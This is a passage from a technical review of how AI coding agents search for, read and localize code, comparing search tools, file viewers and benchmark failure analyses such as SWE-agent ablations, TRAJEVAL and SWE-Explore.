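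The ablation is decent evidence against making agents step through matches. Summarized search beat iterative search by 18 tasks, or 6.0 percentage points, which is about twice the standard error of such a gap. Yang and colleagues also conclude that iterative search was worse than no special search at all, but that gap is only 11 tasks, or 1.3 standard errors. Summarized search beat plain `grep` and `find` by seven tasks, which could easily be chance, so the ablation is weak evidence for replacing these shell commands.

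### What the 50-result limit can hide

SWE-agent withholds the list when a query has more than 50 matches, because a summary only helps if it is short. This keeps a search for a common word such as `name` from adding hundreds of lines to the record, and it prompts the agent to refine its query instead of reading through a long list.

The drawback that Yang and colleagues acknowledge is that each additional query requires another call to the model. The limit also discards information, because a query returns all of its matches if there are 50 or fewer and none if there are more. Suppose a method name has 60 matches, 48 of them in test files and 12 in a single module. A count of matches per file would point the agent to that module. Because the list is withheld, the agent learns only that the name is common and has to guess how to narrow the search.

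If the agent guesses wrong and limits the search to a directory that doesn't contain the fault, it gets a short list with no sign that the relevant match is missing. An agent with only a shell runs a similar risk when it pipes `grep` into `head -50`, which prints the first 50 lines and drops the rest without warning. Showing only the number of matches in each file would avoid most of this. The ablation doesn't show whether that would work better, because it compared whole search interfaces and did not vary the limit.

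### Long searches in the agents of 2026

By 2026, exact repetition had become the smaller part of the problem. Shu and colleagues analyzed 2,500 runs with TraceProbe and found a search loop (at least ten searches or reads in a row) in 45.2% of them, but a redundant search (a query repeated within ten actions) in only 10.1%. So at least 35.1% of all runs had a loop without a redundant search. In these runs, which make up more than three quarters of those with a loop, the agent sent different queries and opened different files.

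TraceProbe compares the text of queries, so it does not count a slightly reworded query as redundant. Some of these long searches may well consist of blind rewording, but the published rates cannot show how many.

Search loops are also more consistently linked with failure than redundant searches are. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of a loop in a resolved run were 0.55 times the odds in a failed run. Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Loops were more common there, appearing in 65.0% of runs, and the odds ratio was 0.64. The odds ratio for redundant searches rose from 0.83 to 1.19, reversing the link. Redundant searches are therefore a poor warning sign of failure in these agents, and loops are a better one, although task difficulty may explain part of the link between loops and failure.

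Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, offer a cleaner comparison because they held the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 Python tasks and varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons. The average run grew from 31.3 actions at the lowest setting to 54.4 at the highest, and about 12.7 of the extra actions were exploration and reading. The number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test fell by 0.5, and they conclude that the added work was not concentrated in unproductive repetition. However, this measure covers only the end of a run, so it would not detect repeated searching before the first edit.

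Loops of the older kind still appear in the literature. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting trajectories as graphs, reports frequent cases on difficult tasks in which agents repeated the same localization or validation actions without making progress. A scaffold can detect such a loop and insert a warning, but a detector based on length alone would also interrupt an agent that is working through a hard problem by reading.

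### Text, embedding and structural search

Better search tools might reduce repeated searching, since an agent that found the right code with its first query would have no reason to send another. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because most comparisons count tool calls or correct answers rather than wasted queries.

Embedding search matches by meaning. It splits the code into chunks and turns each chunk and the query into lists of numbers, so that text with similar content gets similar numbers. It then returns the chunks closest to the query. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding search with a design in which a main agent sends a helper agent to explore with `grep` and similar commands. The comparison used four models and 720 questions about 15 repositories. Embedding search answered 65.2% correctly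 and the helper design 46.2%.

They also sorted the failures by cause. Runs that cycled or stalled without an answer made up 2.9% of the failures with embedding search and 13.5% with the helper, or about 0.6% and 4.7% of all runs. But in 53.6% of the failures with embedding search, the agent made an average of 12.6 tool calls without ever finding the right file, against 24.4% of failures with the helper. One possible reason is that embedding search returns the nearest chunks even when nothing relevant exists. The agent never gets an empty result showing that a name is absent, so it can keep rewording its query as plausible matches come back.

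The designs differ in both their search method and whether a helper does the searching, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method. The hand-off between the main agent and the helper accounted for 41.8% of the helper design's failures. The tasks were questions about code, so the result may not apply to fixing bugs.

Structural search can replace several text searches with one query. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used 2.3 tool calls per question about code when it could query a graph of the repository, and 4.8 when it used `grep` and read files. The graph agent's quality score was 90% of the `grep` agent's, and the `grep` agent did better on questions that needed the full source or every place that calls a function. The call counts do not separate wasted calls from useful ones.

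Hu and colleagues did count waste. They gave agents CodeGraph, a tool for structural search, and compared how often a retrieval returned only code that an earlier one had already returned. The count includes rereading a file as well as repeating a search. The changes were:

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (87 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −84% | −76% |
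| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −25% | +3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | +18% | +35% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | −24% | +13% |

In Claude Code, the waste nearly disappeared, but the cost per task rose by 8% on Verified and 12% on Pro. Each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary retrieval. The agent also stopped using its cheaper helper model, so the expensive main model processed that text. With MiniMax-M3, the agent kept searching as before and also made about six CodeGraph queries per task. Hu and colleagues warn that these behavior counts are noisy, but the cost increases with MiniMax-M3 on both benchmarks exceeded their estimate of chance variation.

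An agent may also leave a new tool unused. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks in which the agent had an optional tool for looking up which functions call each other but mostly used `grep`. The paper proposes writing the callers and callees into the code as short comments, so that an ordinary text search returns a hint for the next step along with the match.

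Changing the agent's instructions reduced waste more consistently than adding CodeGraph. Hu and colleagues added seven general principles to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), including stating a concrete hypothesis before each retrieval and reusing what the agent already had. Redundant retrievals fell in seven of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark, compared with four for CodeGraph. For mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, they fell by 52% on Verified and 44% on Pro, with almost no change in the share of tasks resolved. Cost fell by 42% and 33%, but only part of that saving comes from better searching, because the principles also targeted repeated tests and duplicate scripts. Stating a hypothesis may help most with blind rewording, because the agent can then check the result against what it expected before writing the next query.

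## Scrolling and overlapping reads within a file

An agent that has found the right file still has to find the right lines in it. It sees a long file in pieces, and it can waste steps by paging through pieces it doesn't need or by requesting lines it has already read. The viewing tool largely determines which happens more often.

### What a 100-line window leaves out

Yang and colleagues illustrate SWE-agent's 100-line file viewer from 2024 with an excerpt from `solvers/diophantine.py`, a 3,093-line SymPy file. The excerpt starts at line 401 with `elif total_degree == 3:`, partway through a chain of conditions. The viewer also shows the number of lines above the excerpt (400) and below it (2,684). An agent can use these counts to work out its position in the file, but not where the current function starts or ends, or what other functions the file contains.

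To find out, the agent has to move the window. The next 100 lines may also stop in the middle of a function, so the agent may have to scroll again. Yang and colleagues criticize the Linux programs `more` and `less` because a user can page through a file but can't quickly see which classes and methods it declares and jump to them. Their own viewer doesn't list declarations either.

A partial view can also lead to a bad edit. In an example from pvlib, the agent rewrote the header of the function `basic_chain` and left out the argument `orientation_strategy`. Code further down still used that argument, but the displayed snippet was too short to show the whole function. SWE-agent's syntax check rejected the edit because the name was now undefined.

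### Scrolling compared with searching

Opening `diophantine.py` shows lines 1 to 100, and reaching the end takes 30 scrolls. The four-dollar limit stopped runs after roughly 30 to 40 steps, so reading the whole file would use most of the budget. Even scrolling halfway would take about 15 steps, while successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps in total, and three quarters of them finished within 18. SWE-agent also kept only the last five observations in full, so an agent that reached the end would have about 500 of the file's 3,093 lines still in its context.

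An agent can search a file of any length in two steps, using `search_file` to find the line and `goto` to jump to it. `open` also accepts a line number, so an agent that searches a file before opening it can go straight to the match.

But the agent needs a word to search for, and an issue that describes only a symptom may not provide one. The agent could search for `def`, the keyword that begins a Python function, and use the results as a table of contents, but the files changed by reference patches have 102 functions on average, so SWE-agent's 50-match limit would often prevent this.

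After `open`, GPT-4 Turbo's next command was most often `search_file` (35%), followed by `edit` (25%), `scroll_down` (18%) and `goto` (9%). Once the agent had scrolled, though, it tended to scroll again. Yang and colleagues report that four `scroll_down` commands in a row typically led to more, and they list this among the common failure modes.

This does not show that scrolling causes more scrolling, because an agent that has scrolled four times is in a long file and probably hasn't found what it needs, so a fifth scroll is likely anyway. Among the 286 runs that resolved their task on the full benchmark, three scrolls in a row also occurred six times at steps 6 to 8, compared with 29 times for `open`, `search_file`, `goto` at steps 5 to 7. These counts cover only resolved runs, so they don't show whether agents that scrolled failed more often.

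### The effect of window size

Yang and colleagues tested three settings of the viewer with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks:

| Lines shown at once | Tasks resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 54 | 18.0% |
| Whole file | 38 | 12.7% |

A small window might hurt the agent by adding scrolls and splitting up long functions. With a 30-line window, `diophantine.py` takes 103 scrolls instead of 30, and a 90-line function fills at least three windows, so the agent has to piece it together from separate observations.

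Showing the whole file removes the need to scroll but adds a lot of text to the record. At roughly ten tokens per line, `diophantine.py` is about 31,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's context window. Yang and colleagues observed that runs with several large observations reached the cost limit after fewer steps. They also cite earlier research showing that distracting text makes models perform worse.

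The viewer also affects editing. SWE-agent shows the changed code after each edit, and when it rejects an edit, it prints both the failed version and the original. If those views follow the window setting, one rejected edit to `diophantine.py` would add more than 6,000 lines to the record in the whole-file version. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of the GPT-4 Turbo runs had at least one rejected edit, so some of the loss with whole files may come from this edit output rather than from reading.

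The gap between 100 lines and the whole file is 16 tasks, or about 1.8 standard errors, which is moderate evidence against whole files for this model. The gap between 100 and 30 lines is 11 tasks, or 1.2 standard errors, and could well be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues had also compared windows of 100 and 200 lines while tuning the system, running each setting five times on 37 development tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo, the 100-line window did better under all four combinations of the other settings. In the best combination, the agent resolved 15.1% of tasks with 100 lines and 10.8% with 200. With Claude 3 Opus, each window size did better in two combinations, and all scores fell between 5.4% and 8.1%. Either the best window size differed between the two models, or Claude 3 Opus resolved too few tasks for a difference to show. Either way, the 100-line window was tuned for GPT-4 Turbo and is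 not a general rule.

### Overlapping line ranges

Many later tools let the agent request a range of lines directly. Yang and colleagues had argued against this in 2024 because an agent that has printed the first 100 lines with `sed` must calculate a new first and last line to see the next 100. SWE-agent had switched to line ranges by the time Liu and colleagues ran it in 2025. The agent no longer had to page through a file, but it could request overlapping ranges.

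Liu and colleagues' Scroll anti-pattern covers such overlaps. The name is confusing, because paging with the old `scroll_down` command would not count: each scroll moved the window by its full 100 lines. In their example, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 read `dataarray.py` three times in a row:

| View | Lines requested | Lines printed | New lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2820–2850 | 31 | 31 |
| Second | 2827–2850 | 24 | 0 |
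| Third | 2827–2900 | 74 | 50 |

The agent received 129 lines, of which 48 were repeats. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent did not know where the function ended and needed several views to capture the whole body. This explains why the third view extended the range by 50 lines, but not why the agent requested the second, which returned only code it had just read. This is a guess, but the agent may have noticed that the function began at line 2827 and corrected the start of the range without extending the end.

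One view of lines 2820 to 2900 would have been enough, so the mistake cost two steps. Asking for a longer range in the first place is usually the cheaper error. Suppose an agent reads 100 lines too many. At ten tokens per line, this adds 1,000 tokens to every later step, or 20,000 tokens over 20 steps. If it reads too few lines when the record already holds 40,000 tokens, the extra step sends all 40,000 to the model again. (Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, which narrows the difference.)

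The closest available measure for 2026 agents is Shu and colleagues' re-read churn rule. It flagged more than a third of runs, but it doesn't distinguish overlapping ranges from consecutive ones.

### Whole-file reads and larger context windows

Larger context windows make it more practical to read a file in one go. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the `read_file` command returns a file with line numbers, and the scaffold cuts any result off at 24,000 characters. At 40 characters per line, that is about 600 lines, six times the 2024 window but still a fraction of `diophantine.py`. The agent can also issue up to eight read-only commands in one step, so it can read several pieces of code without taking several steps, though this still uses up tokens.

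Fan and colleagues tested four models on SWE-bench Verified with context limits from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the scaffold kept the full record, an average of 78.7% of runs overflowed at the smallest limit and 8.7% at the largest. At 32,000 tokens, most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. When the scaffold shortened or summarized old results, no run overflowed at any limit. These figures cover the output of every command, not just file reads, so they measure the total context a run needs rather than the share used by scrolling.

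### Endless file reading

An agent with more room may still keep reading. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) studied failures on tasks whose reference patches change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. They limited SWE-agent to 50 steps and two dollars per task, then gave GPT-5 the last 20 steps of each failed run and had it choose one cause. One category, which includes scrolling but is much broader, covers agents that keep reading the same files, searching for keywords and viewing snippets without ever starting on a change.

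Deng and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 showed endless file reading in 17.0% of its failures. Their results table has no category of that name, but it classifies 101 of Sonnet 4's 533 failures (18.9%) as "stuck in loop". The two labels probably refer to much the same behavior, though the figures don't match. By the table's counts, the "stuck in loop" share was 10.4% for Qwen3 32B, at most 1% for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and zero for GPT-4o. All the models used the same scaffold, so the tools alone cannot explain why Sonnet 4 kept reading.

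The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The table categorizes 789 failed GPT-4o runs, but the public set contains only 731 tasks. OpenAI also estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Faulty tests can't explain why an agent never submitted a patch, but an incomplete or contradictory task description might well lead it to keep reading.

The two-dollar cost limit may also have stopped some runs that only appeared to be reading endlessly. Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks under that limit. It resolved 42.7% in the main results, for which Deng and colleagues mention a limit of 50 steps but none on cost. If the cost limit explains most of that gap, it also stopped many runs that would have reached a correct fix, and GPT-5 could easily have mistaken some of those for loops. Another 171 of Sonnet 4's failures were in a category for long-context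 problems. GPT-5 had to choose between that category and endless reading for any run that read until its context window was full.

### Outlines and whole-function views

If agents read overlapping ranges because they lack the line numbers where functions end, the tool could supply them. An outline lists the classes and functions in a file with their first and last lines, so the agent can request an exact range. A whole-function view takes a function's name and returns the complete function. In the `dataarray.py` example, a whole-function view would have replaced three reads with one, while an outline would have replaced them with two, one for the outline and one for the exact range.

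An outline is also short. At one line per function, the outline of a file with 102 functions is about as long as a single window of the 2024 viewer. The agent can look through it without knowing a search term, which helps because agents are most likely to scroll when they don't have one.

Neither view covers everything in a file. An outline limited to classes and functions would omit constants such as `APPARENT_ZENITH_MODELS`, which is defined outside any function at line 12 of pvlib's `atmosphere.py`. A very long function may still exceed the tool's output limit. The scaffold also needs a parser for each programming language, whereas a line range works on any text file.

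There is little evidence that these views help. Liu and colleagues propose navigation tools based on code structure as future work, and Yang and colleagues did not include an outline in their ablation. Deng and colleagues report that AutoCodeRover, which returns classes and methods by name, resolved 19% of the Lite tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0%, but a one-point difference between two entire systems is almost no evidence about the effect of the view.

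Fan and colleagues took away the dedicated commands for reading, searching and editing and left the agent only a shell. Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4% of tasks resolved, while Nemotron-3 550B rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost. An outline command could likewise help one model and be no use to another. To find out, researchers would have to keep the search and editing commands fixed, have agents read by line range in some runs and by whole function in others, and count the lines each agent read twice as well as the tasks it resolved.

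## Opening and editing plausible but wrong code

Efficient reading doesn't help an agent that has opened the wrong file. Code can match the wording of an issue, sit in a directory with the right sort of name, and even raise the reported error, while the fault lies somewhere else. An agent can miss the right code in four ways:

1. It never opens the file that has to change.
2. It opens the file but doesn't read the relevant function.
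3. It reads the function but edits another one.
4. It repairs the place where the error appears instead of the cause.

Kim and colleagues use a program called TRAJEVAL to compare a run with the reference patch. It classifies the first three as Search, Read and Edit-Target failures. It has no category for symptom fixes because it tracks where an agent edited, not whether the edit addressed the cause.

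### What misleads an agent

An agent takes its first search terms from the issue, which usually describes the symptom rather than the code that caused it. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that `fowlkes_mallows_score` raised a `RuntimeWarning` on large inputs. The function, in `supervised.py`, multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the product overflowed. A keyword search that ranked text by its similarity to the issue returned an issue template, the contributors' guide and two documentation pages, where words such as "overflow" are far more common than in the code. All five general-purpose coding agents in the comparison found the function, probably because its name was in the issue's title and they could search for it exactly.

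Agents can confuse directories or functions that have similar names or do similar jobs. An agent may choose the wrong one of two directories with nearly the same name and never open the right file. Inside the right file, it may read a function whose name resembles the issue and stop before reaching the one that implements the relevant behavior. If two functions do almost the same job, it may read both and edit the wrong one. *RepoNav* also notes that an agent still has to compare several candidate functions after reaching a relevant file.

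Some issues include a stack trace, which lists the function calls that were active when the program failed, with a file and line for each. The trace helps a lot if the faulty function is on the list, but it omits functions that had already returned. Suppose `load_settings` reads a number as text and returns it, and `compute_total` later fails when it tries to add that text to a number. The trace names `compute_total` and its callers but not `load_settings`. An agent that relies on the trace may never open the file that defines `load_settings`, or may open it to check a default value and miss the function. It may even read `load_settings`, overlook the problem, and convert the text inside `compute_total`. The reported error then disappears, but any other code that uses the setting still receives text. These mistakes are inferred from how traces work, which doesn't show how often agents make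 them.

Symptom fixes occur in real runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares three agents on sympy-12236, an issue in which dividing polynomials gives a wrong result. The reference patch changes a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials. OpenHands and Prometheus both reproduced the error, attributed it to how the `apart` function handles symbols, and added code there. The OpenHands patch gave the expected output in the agent's own tests but failed the benchmark's test of the division method. SWE-agent suspected the division itself and resolved the task, though with a different fix from the reference patch.

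The wording of the django-11964 issue pointed away from the cause. It reported unexpected types in Django model objects whose fields use a fixed set of choices. OpenHands changed the logic for database queries and field validation. Prometheus traced the problem to how a choice is converted to text and resolved the task by changing that conversion.

An agent can also read the right file and decide not to edit it. Kim and colleagues inspected ten failed runs in which the agent had viewed the file that the reference patch changes but never tried to edit it. In six of them, the agent read the file thoroughly, 5.2 times on average, and concluded that the fix belonged in a neighbouring module. For example, one agent tried to fix a bug in Django's `bulk_create` method, which is in `query.py`, by editing `postgresql/operations.py`.

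### Wrong turns among neighbouring files

Two of Liu and colleagues' anti-patterns, ZoomOut and OverlyDeepZoom, concern moves among similar directories and files. ZoomOut is a move back to a shallower level of the repository. Their example comes from the django-10973 run with DeepSeek-V3, where the agent entered a directory named `postgres`, the name used in the original ticket, and had to return to the parent directory before it could enter `postgresql`.

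The mistake in that run was entering `postgres`, and going back up was the right response. An agent that stayed in the wrong directory and edited a file there would have done worse, but its run would not have matched the ZoomOut pattern. The pattern therefore counts recoveries and misses runs in which the agent never noticed its error.

OverlyDeepZoom is repeated viewing in one place without edits. In one example, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 had narrowed its search to a directory named `coordinates` by step 2. It then opened four sibling files, `itrs.py`, `altaz.py`, `hadec.py` and `icrs_observed_transforms.py`, over steps 3 to 6, and made the repair at step 7. The file names refer to astronomical coordinate systems and conversions between them, so any of the four could plausibly have contained the fault.

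That agent lost perhaps three steps. Liu and colleagues also describe worse cases, in which the agent never finds the right location or makes an edit that fails. The risk increases as the files become more similar, because a sibling file that handles a similar case often contains code that looks as if it could cause the bug.

### Where failed runs went wrong

TRAJEVAL's fourth category, Edit-Quality, covers patches that fail the tests although the agent edited the right functions. With SWE-agent, the failures divided as follows:

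| Model | Search | Read | Edit-Target | Edit-Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| Average of seven models | 19.3% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 56.9% |
| **PolyBench Verified** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
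| Qwen3-235B | 38.3% | 25.8% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of seven models | 47.0% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

On the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 failed to see the right code in about 18 runs (Search and Read failures). It had about 34 Edit-Target failures, so when it edited the wrong place, it had usually read the right function without changing it.

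However, an Edit-Target failure doesn't always mean that the agent chose the wrong function. Qwen3-32B, which had the highest Edit-Target share at 27.3%, also failed in 7.4% of its text replacements and 21.1% of its attempts to create a file. In some of these runs, the model may have chosen the right function but failed to change it.

Kim and colleagues divided the 914 Edit-Quality failures on Verified into finer categories and found that in 161 (17.6%) the agent had edited the wrong function in the right file. This seems to conflict with the definition of Edit-Quality, which requires edits to at least half of the right functions. Both labels can apply to a run if the agent edited the right function, abandoned that edit, and submitted a change to another function. But the rule for assigning the finer categories measures how much the edits overlap with the text of the reference patch and how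 often the agent edited the file, so the 161 may also include runs that changed the right function in the wrong place.

If the label is accurate, 20.7% of GPT-5's Edit-Quality failures are also location failures. Counting them raises the share of its failed runs with a location error from 31.9% to about 46%.

### Other counts of the same failures

In Yang and colleagues' 2024 classification of SWE-agent's unresolved runs, "failed to find relevant file" and "failed to find edit location" together account for at most a quarter. TRAJEVAL's average for Search and Read on Verified is similar, at 28.3%, but the models, tasks and definitions all differ, so the similarity means little.

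Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether each submitted patch changed every file and every function that the reference patch changes. They used runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus from late 2024 to August 2025, and the ranges below cover the three agents:

| Patches that changed | Verified, resolved | Verified, failed | Lite, resolved | Lite, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reference file | 92.2–95.8% | 59.3–67.1% | 93.5–97.3% | 72.5–81.4% |
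| Every reference function | 27.9–31.9% | 13.8–16.1% | 21.3–33.5% | 18.0–27.2% |

The study's abstract gives figures for failed patches only on Lite, and these suggest that most failures happen after the agent has found the file. On Verified, at least a third of the failed patches left some reference file unchanged, and Majgaonkar and colleagues call file localization a bottleneck there. They suggest that clearer tasks may expose weaknesses in some agents. A simpler explanation is that Lite was limited to self-contained fixes, while Verified also has patches to several files, so an agent has more chances to miss one.

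These shares are much higher than GPT-5's 6.7% Search share partly because the test is stricter. A patch fails if it leaves any reference file unchanged, even one the agent opened. TRAJEVAL only requires the agent to have viewed half of the reference files.

The function-level figures are harder to explain. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that about 70% of the successful patches on Verified left at least one reference function unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that only 8.6% of resolved runs edited less than 80% of the reference functions, and that different models' successful patches nearly always changed the same functions. Differences between agents are unlikely to explain such a large gap, which more likely comes from how each study extracted function names from patches. Until someone applies both methods to the same patches, the file-level results are more trustworthy than the function-level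 ones.

### When "localization is solved" holds

For GPT-5, finding and reading the code is roughly a solved problem on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same isn't true of Qwen3-8B, which failed at Search in 41.1% of its analyzed failures, so bad fixes alone don't explain why agents fail.

It also doesn't hold for GPT-5 on the multilingual PolyBench Verified, where the agent's Search and Read failures come to about 125 of 382 tasks, or one in three, compared with one in 28 on SWE-bench Verified. Read failures, in which the agent opened enough of the right files but saw too few of the right functions, were the largest category, at 41.3%. The Read share was also high when GPT-5 ran in OpenHands (36.6%) and in the shell-only LiveSWEAgent (54.8%), so SWE-agent's tools can't be the only reason.

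The average Search share rose from 19.3% to 47.0% between the benchmarks, but Qwen3-8B inflates the second figure. On PolyBench it never used SWE-agent's viewing and editing commands, and nearly all its failures counted as Search. Without Qwen3-8B, the average still rises from about 15% to about 36%. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of finding files in multilingual repositories. But the two benchmarks also draw on different projects, and when the team compared how edits failed, the choice of projects and issues seemed to matter more than the language.

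Familiarity with the SWE-bench projects probably helps as well. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on rewritten versions of the Verified repositories that behaved exactly like the originals. The share of tasks resolved on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more actions, and 81.6 to 83.6% of the extra ones were for exploration and localization. The rewritten code may be harder to read, which could explain part of the drop, but the result fits the earlier evidence that familiar projects are easier to navigate.

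### Right file, missing lines

TRAJEVAL shows whether an agent saw a function that the patch changes, but a fix often depends on code that stays unchanged. SWE-Explore measures how much of this wider context an agent finds. It contains 848 issues, 547 of them in Python, from 203 projects in 10 programming languages. The agent receives an issue and a repository and, without writing a patch, returns a ranked list of up to five regions, each given as a file path with a first and last line.

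Zhang and colleagues built the reference from successful runs by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every issue had at least two such runs, and its core is the set of lines that all of them read. If one agent read lines 40 to 80 of `parser.py` and another read lines 60 to 100, the core contains lines 60 to 80. A language model then proposed additions where different agents had relied on different evidence, and the researchers checked each addition by hand. The average core has 4.7 regions in 4.3 files, totaling 1,578 lines, while the average patch changes only 1.4 files.

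The benchmark scores an answer for precision (the share of returned lines that are in the core), line recall (the share of core lines returned) and the share of core files reached. It also rewards an agent for putting useful code first:

$$\text{DCG@}500 = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+2)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the number of new core lines in the region at position $i$, counting from 0, and the sum covers only the regions that fit within the first 500 lines of the answer. If an agent returns a region with 40 core lines and then one with 20, it scores $40 + 20/1.585 \approx 52.6$. The opposite order scores about 45.2. Dividing by the best possible score within 500 lines gives nDCG@500, which has a maximum of 1.

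Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents with GPT-5.4. They also tested whether the returned code regions were enough for a repair by having a separate agent write patches for 150 issues while seeing only those regions.

| Source of the regions | Core files reached | Precision | Line recall | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 59.8% | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 52.3% | 19.4% | 50.3% |
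| OpenHands | 64.5% | 48.9% | 17.9% | 47.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64.0% | 53.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| AweAgent | 68.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 28.0% | 68.0% | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 54.0% | 64.2% | 19.1% | 44.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 12.9% | 29.5% | 3.3% | 45.3% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| BM25 (keyword ranking) | 7.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| The reference core itself | 92.3% | 100% | 95.3% | 59.7% |

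The general-purpose coding agents in the first five rows reached about two thirds of the core files and ranked useful code early, with nDCG@500 between 0.87 and 0.95, but returned only 14 to 19% of the core lines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents find the right files but miss many of the important lines in them.

The low line recall partly reflects the design of the test. To cover 1,578 lines with five regions, an agent would need regions averaging more than 300 lines, and most agents returned spans about the size of a function. The core also records what successful agents read rather than what they needed, so if every successful run printed a whole file, the core includes all of its lines. The finding about files slightly overstates the agents' success, since they missed a third of the files.

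The repair agent resolved fewer issues when context was missing. It resolved 59.7% with the reference core and between 41% and 50% with the general agents' regions. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with only part of the core. On the easier issues, its success rate stayed low with up to half of the core regions and jumped with three quarters. Irrelevant code barely lowered the rate once enough of the core was included. On the harder issues, the amount of context made much less difference.

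This doesn't establish that line recall is the measure to improve. Across all the tools, repair rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the share of core files reached and only 0.62 with line recall (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). When Zhang and colleagues compared rankings instead, line recall had the stronger correlation, at 0.80 against 0.70. Recall within the first 100 returned lines correlated well with repair rates by both methods, which suggests that an agent gains most by finding a few important passages early. The repair agent in this experiment also couldn't open the rest of a file later, as an agent in an ordinary run can.

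### Following calls and definitions

Structural search could prevent several of these misses. RepoSearcher, one of the systems that *A^2Agent* (2026) describes, has four commands. One returns the directory tree, and the other three take the name of a class, function or method and return its whole body. Searching by name finds a function in any directory, so a wrong guess about the layout does no harm. Returning the whole body also makes it harder to overlook the relevant lines in the right file.

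Tools that follow calls between functions could help agents avoid fixing only the symptom. In the stack trace example, some function probably calls both `load_settings` and `compute_total`. If the agent looks up the caller of `compute_total` and lists that caller's other calls, it finds `load_settings`, which the trace doesn't mention. The agent still needs a function name to start from and has to work out which of these functions is at fault. A call graph built from the source code can also miss calls that Python resolves only at runtime.

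AutoCodeRover (2024) provides lookups of classes and methods. LocAgent (2025) guides its agent with a graph of the repository, and OrcaLoca (2025) is also built for localization. *Issue Localization via LLM-Driven Iterative Code Graph Searching* (2025) introduced CoSIL, which repeatedly searches a graph of the code. SWE-Explore compares all four with general agents that use the same model, which removes a common confounder.

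LocAgent and AutoCodeRover returned less irrelevant code than any of the general agents, but they reached fewer core files. The repair agent resolved 44.7% of the issues when given the regions from either tool, which is within the range for the general agents. The experiment therefore shows no gain in repairs, but it couldn't have detected a small one, because with 150 issues each resolution rate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

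The test may also undervalue these tools because they look for code to change, while the core includes code that agents only read, such as tests. On the scikit-learn issue, all four localization tools found `supervised.py` and none returned the test file. AutoCodeRover and OrcaLoca each returned only one region, although the limit was five. OrcaLoca reached only 12.9% of the core files, yet its regions led to repairs on 45.3% of the 150 issues used for repairs. Empty answers score zero, and OrcaLoca returned almost no irrelevant regions, so it probably gave no answer on many of the 848 issues and did better on those 150.

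CoSIL is the exception. It returned 78.8% of the core lines, and the repair agent did almost as well with its regions as with the reference core. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its repeated graph search is an important reason. But on the scikit-learn issue, CoSIL returned whole files, and four of the five were irrelevant. Returning whole files raises line recall however the tool found them, and it especially helps a repair agent that can't open anything else. The general agents reached more of the core files than CoSIL did, so they might match its recall if they also returned whole files. Without that comparison, CoSIL's result is weak evidence that graph search improves recall.

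Prometheus, which stores the code in a graph database, showed no clear advantage either. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 83% of its patches on Verified changed every reference file, whether or not they resolved the task, compared with 81% for SWE-agent and 79% for OpenHands. On Lite, the figure was 79% for Prometheus, 90% for SWE-agent and 86% for OpenHands. The agents used different models, and Prometheus used GPT-4o on Lite and Devstral Medium on Verified, so the differences may have nothing to do with the graph.

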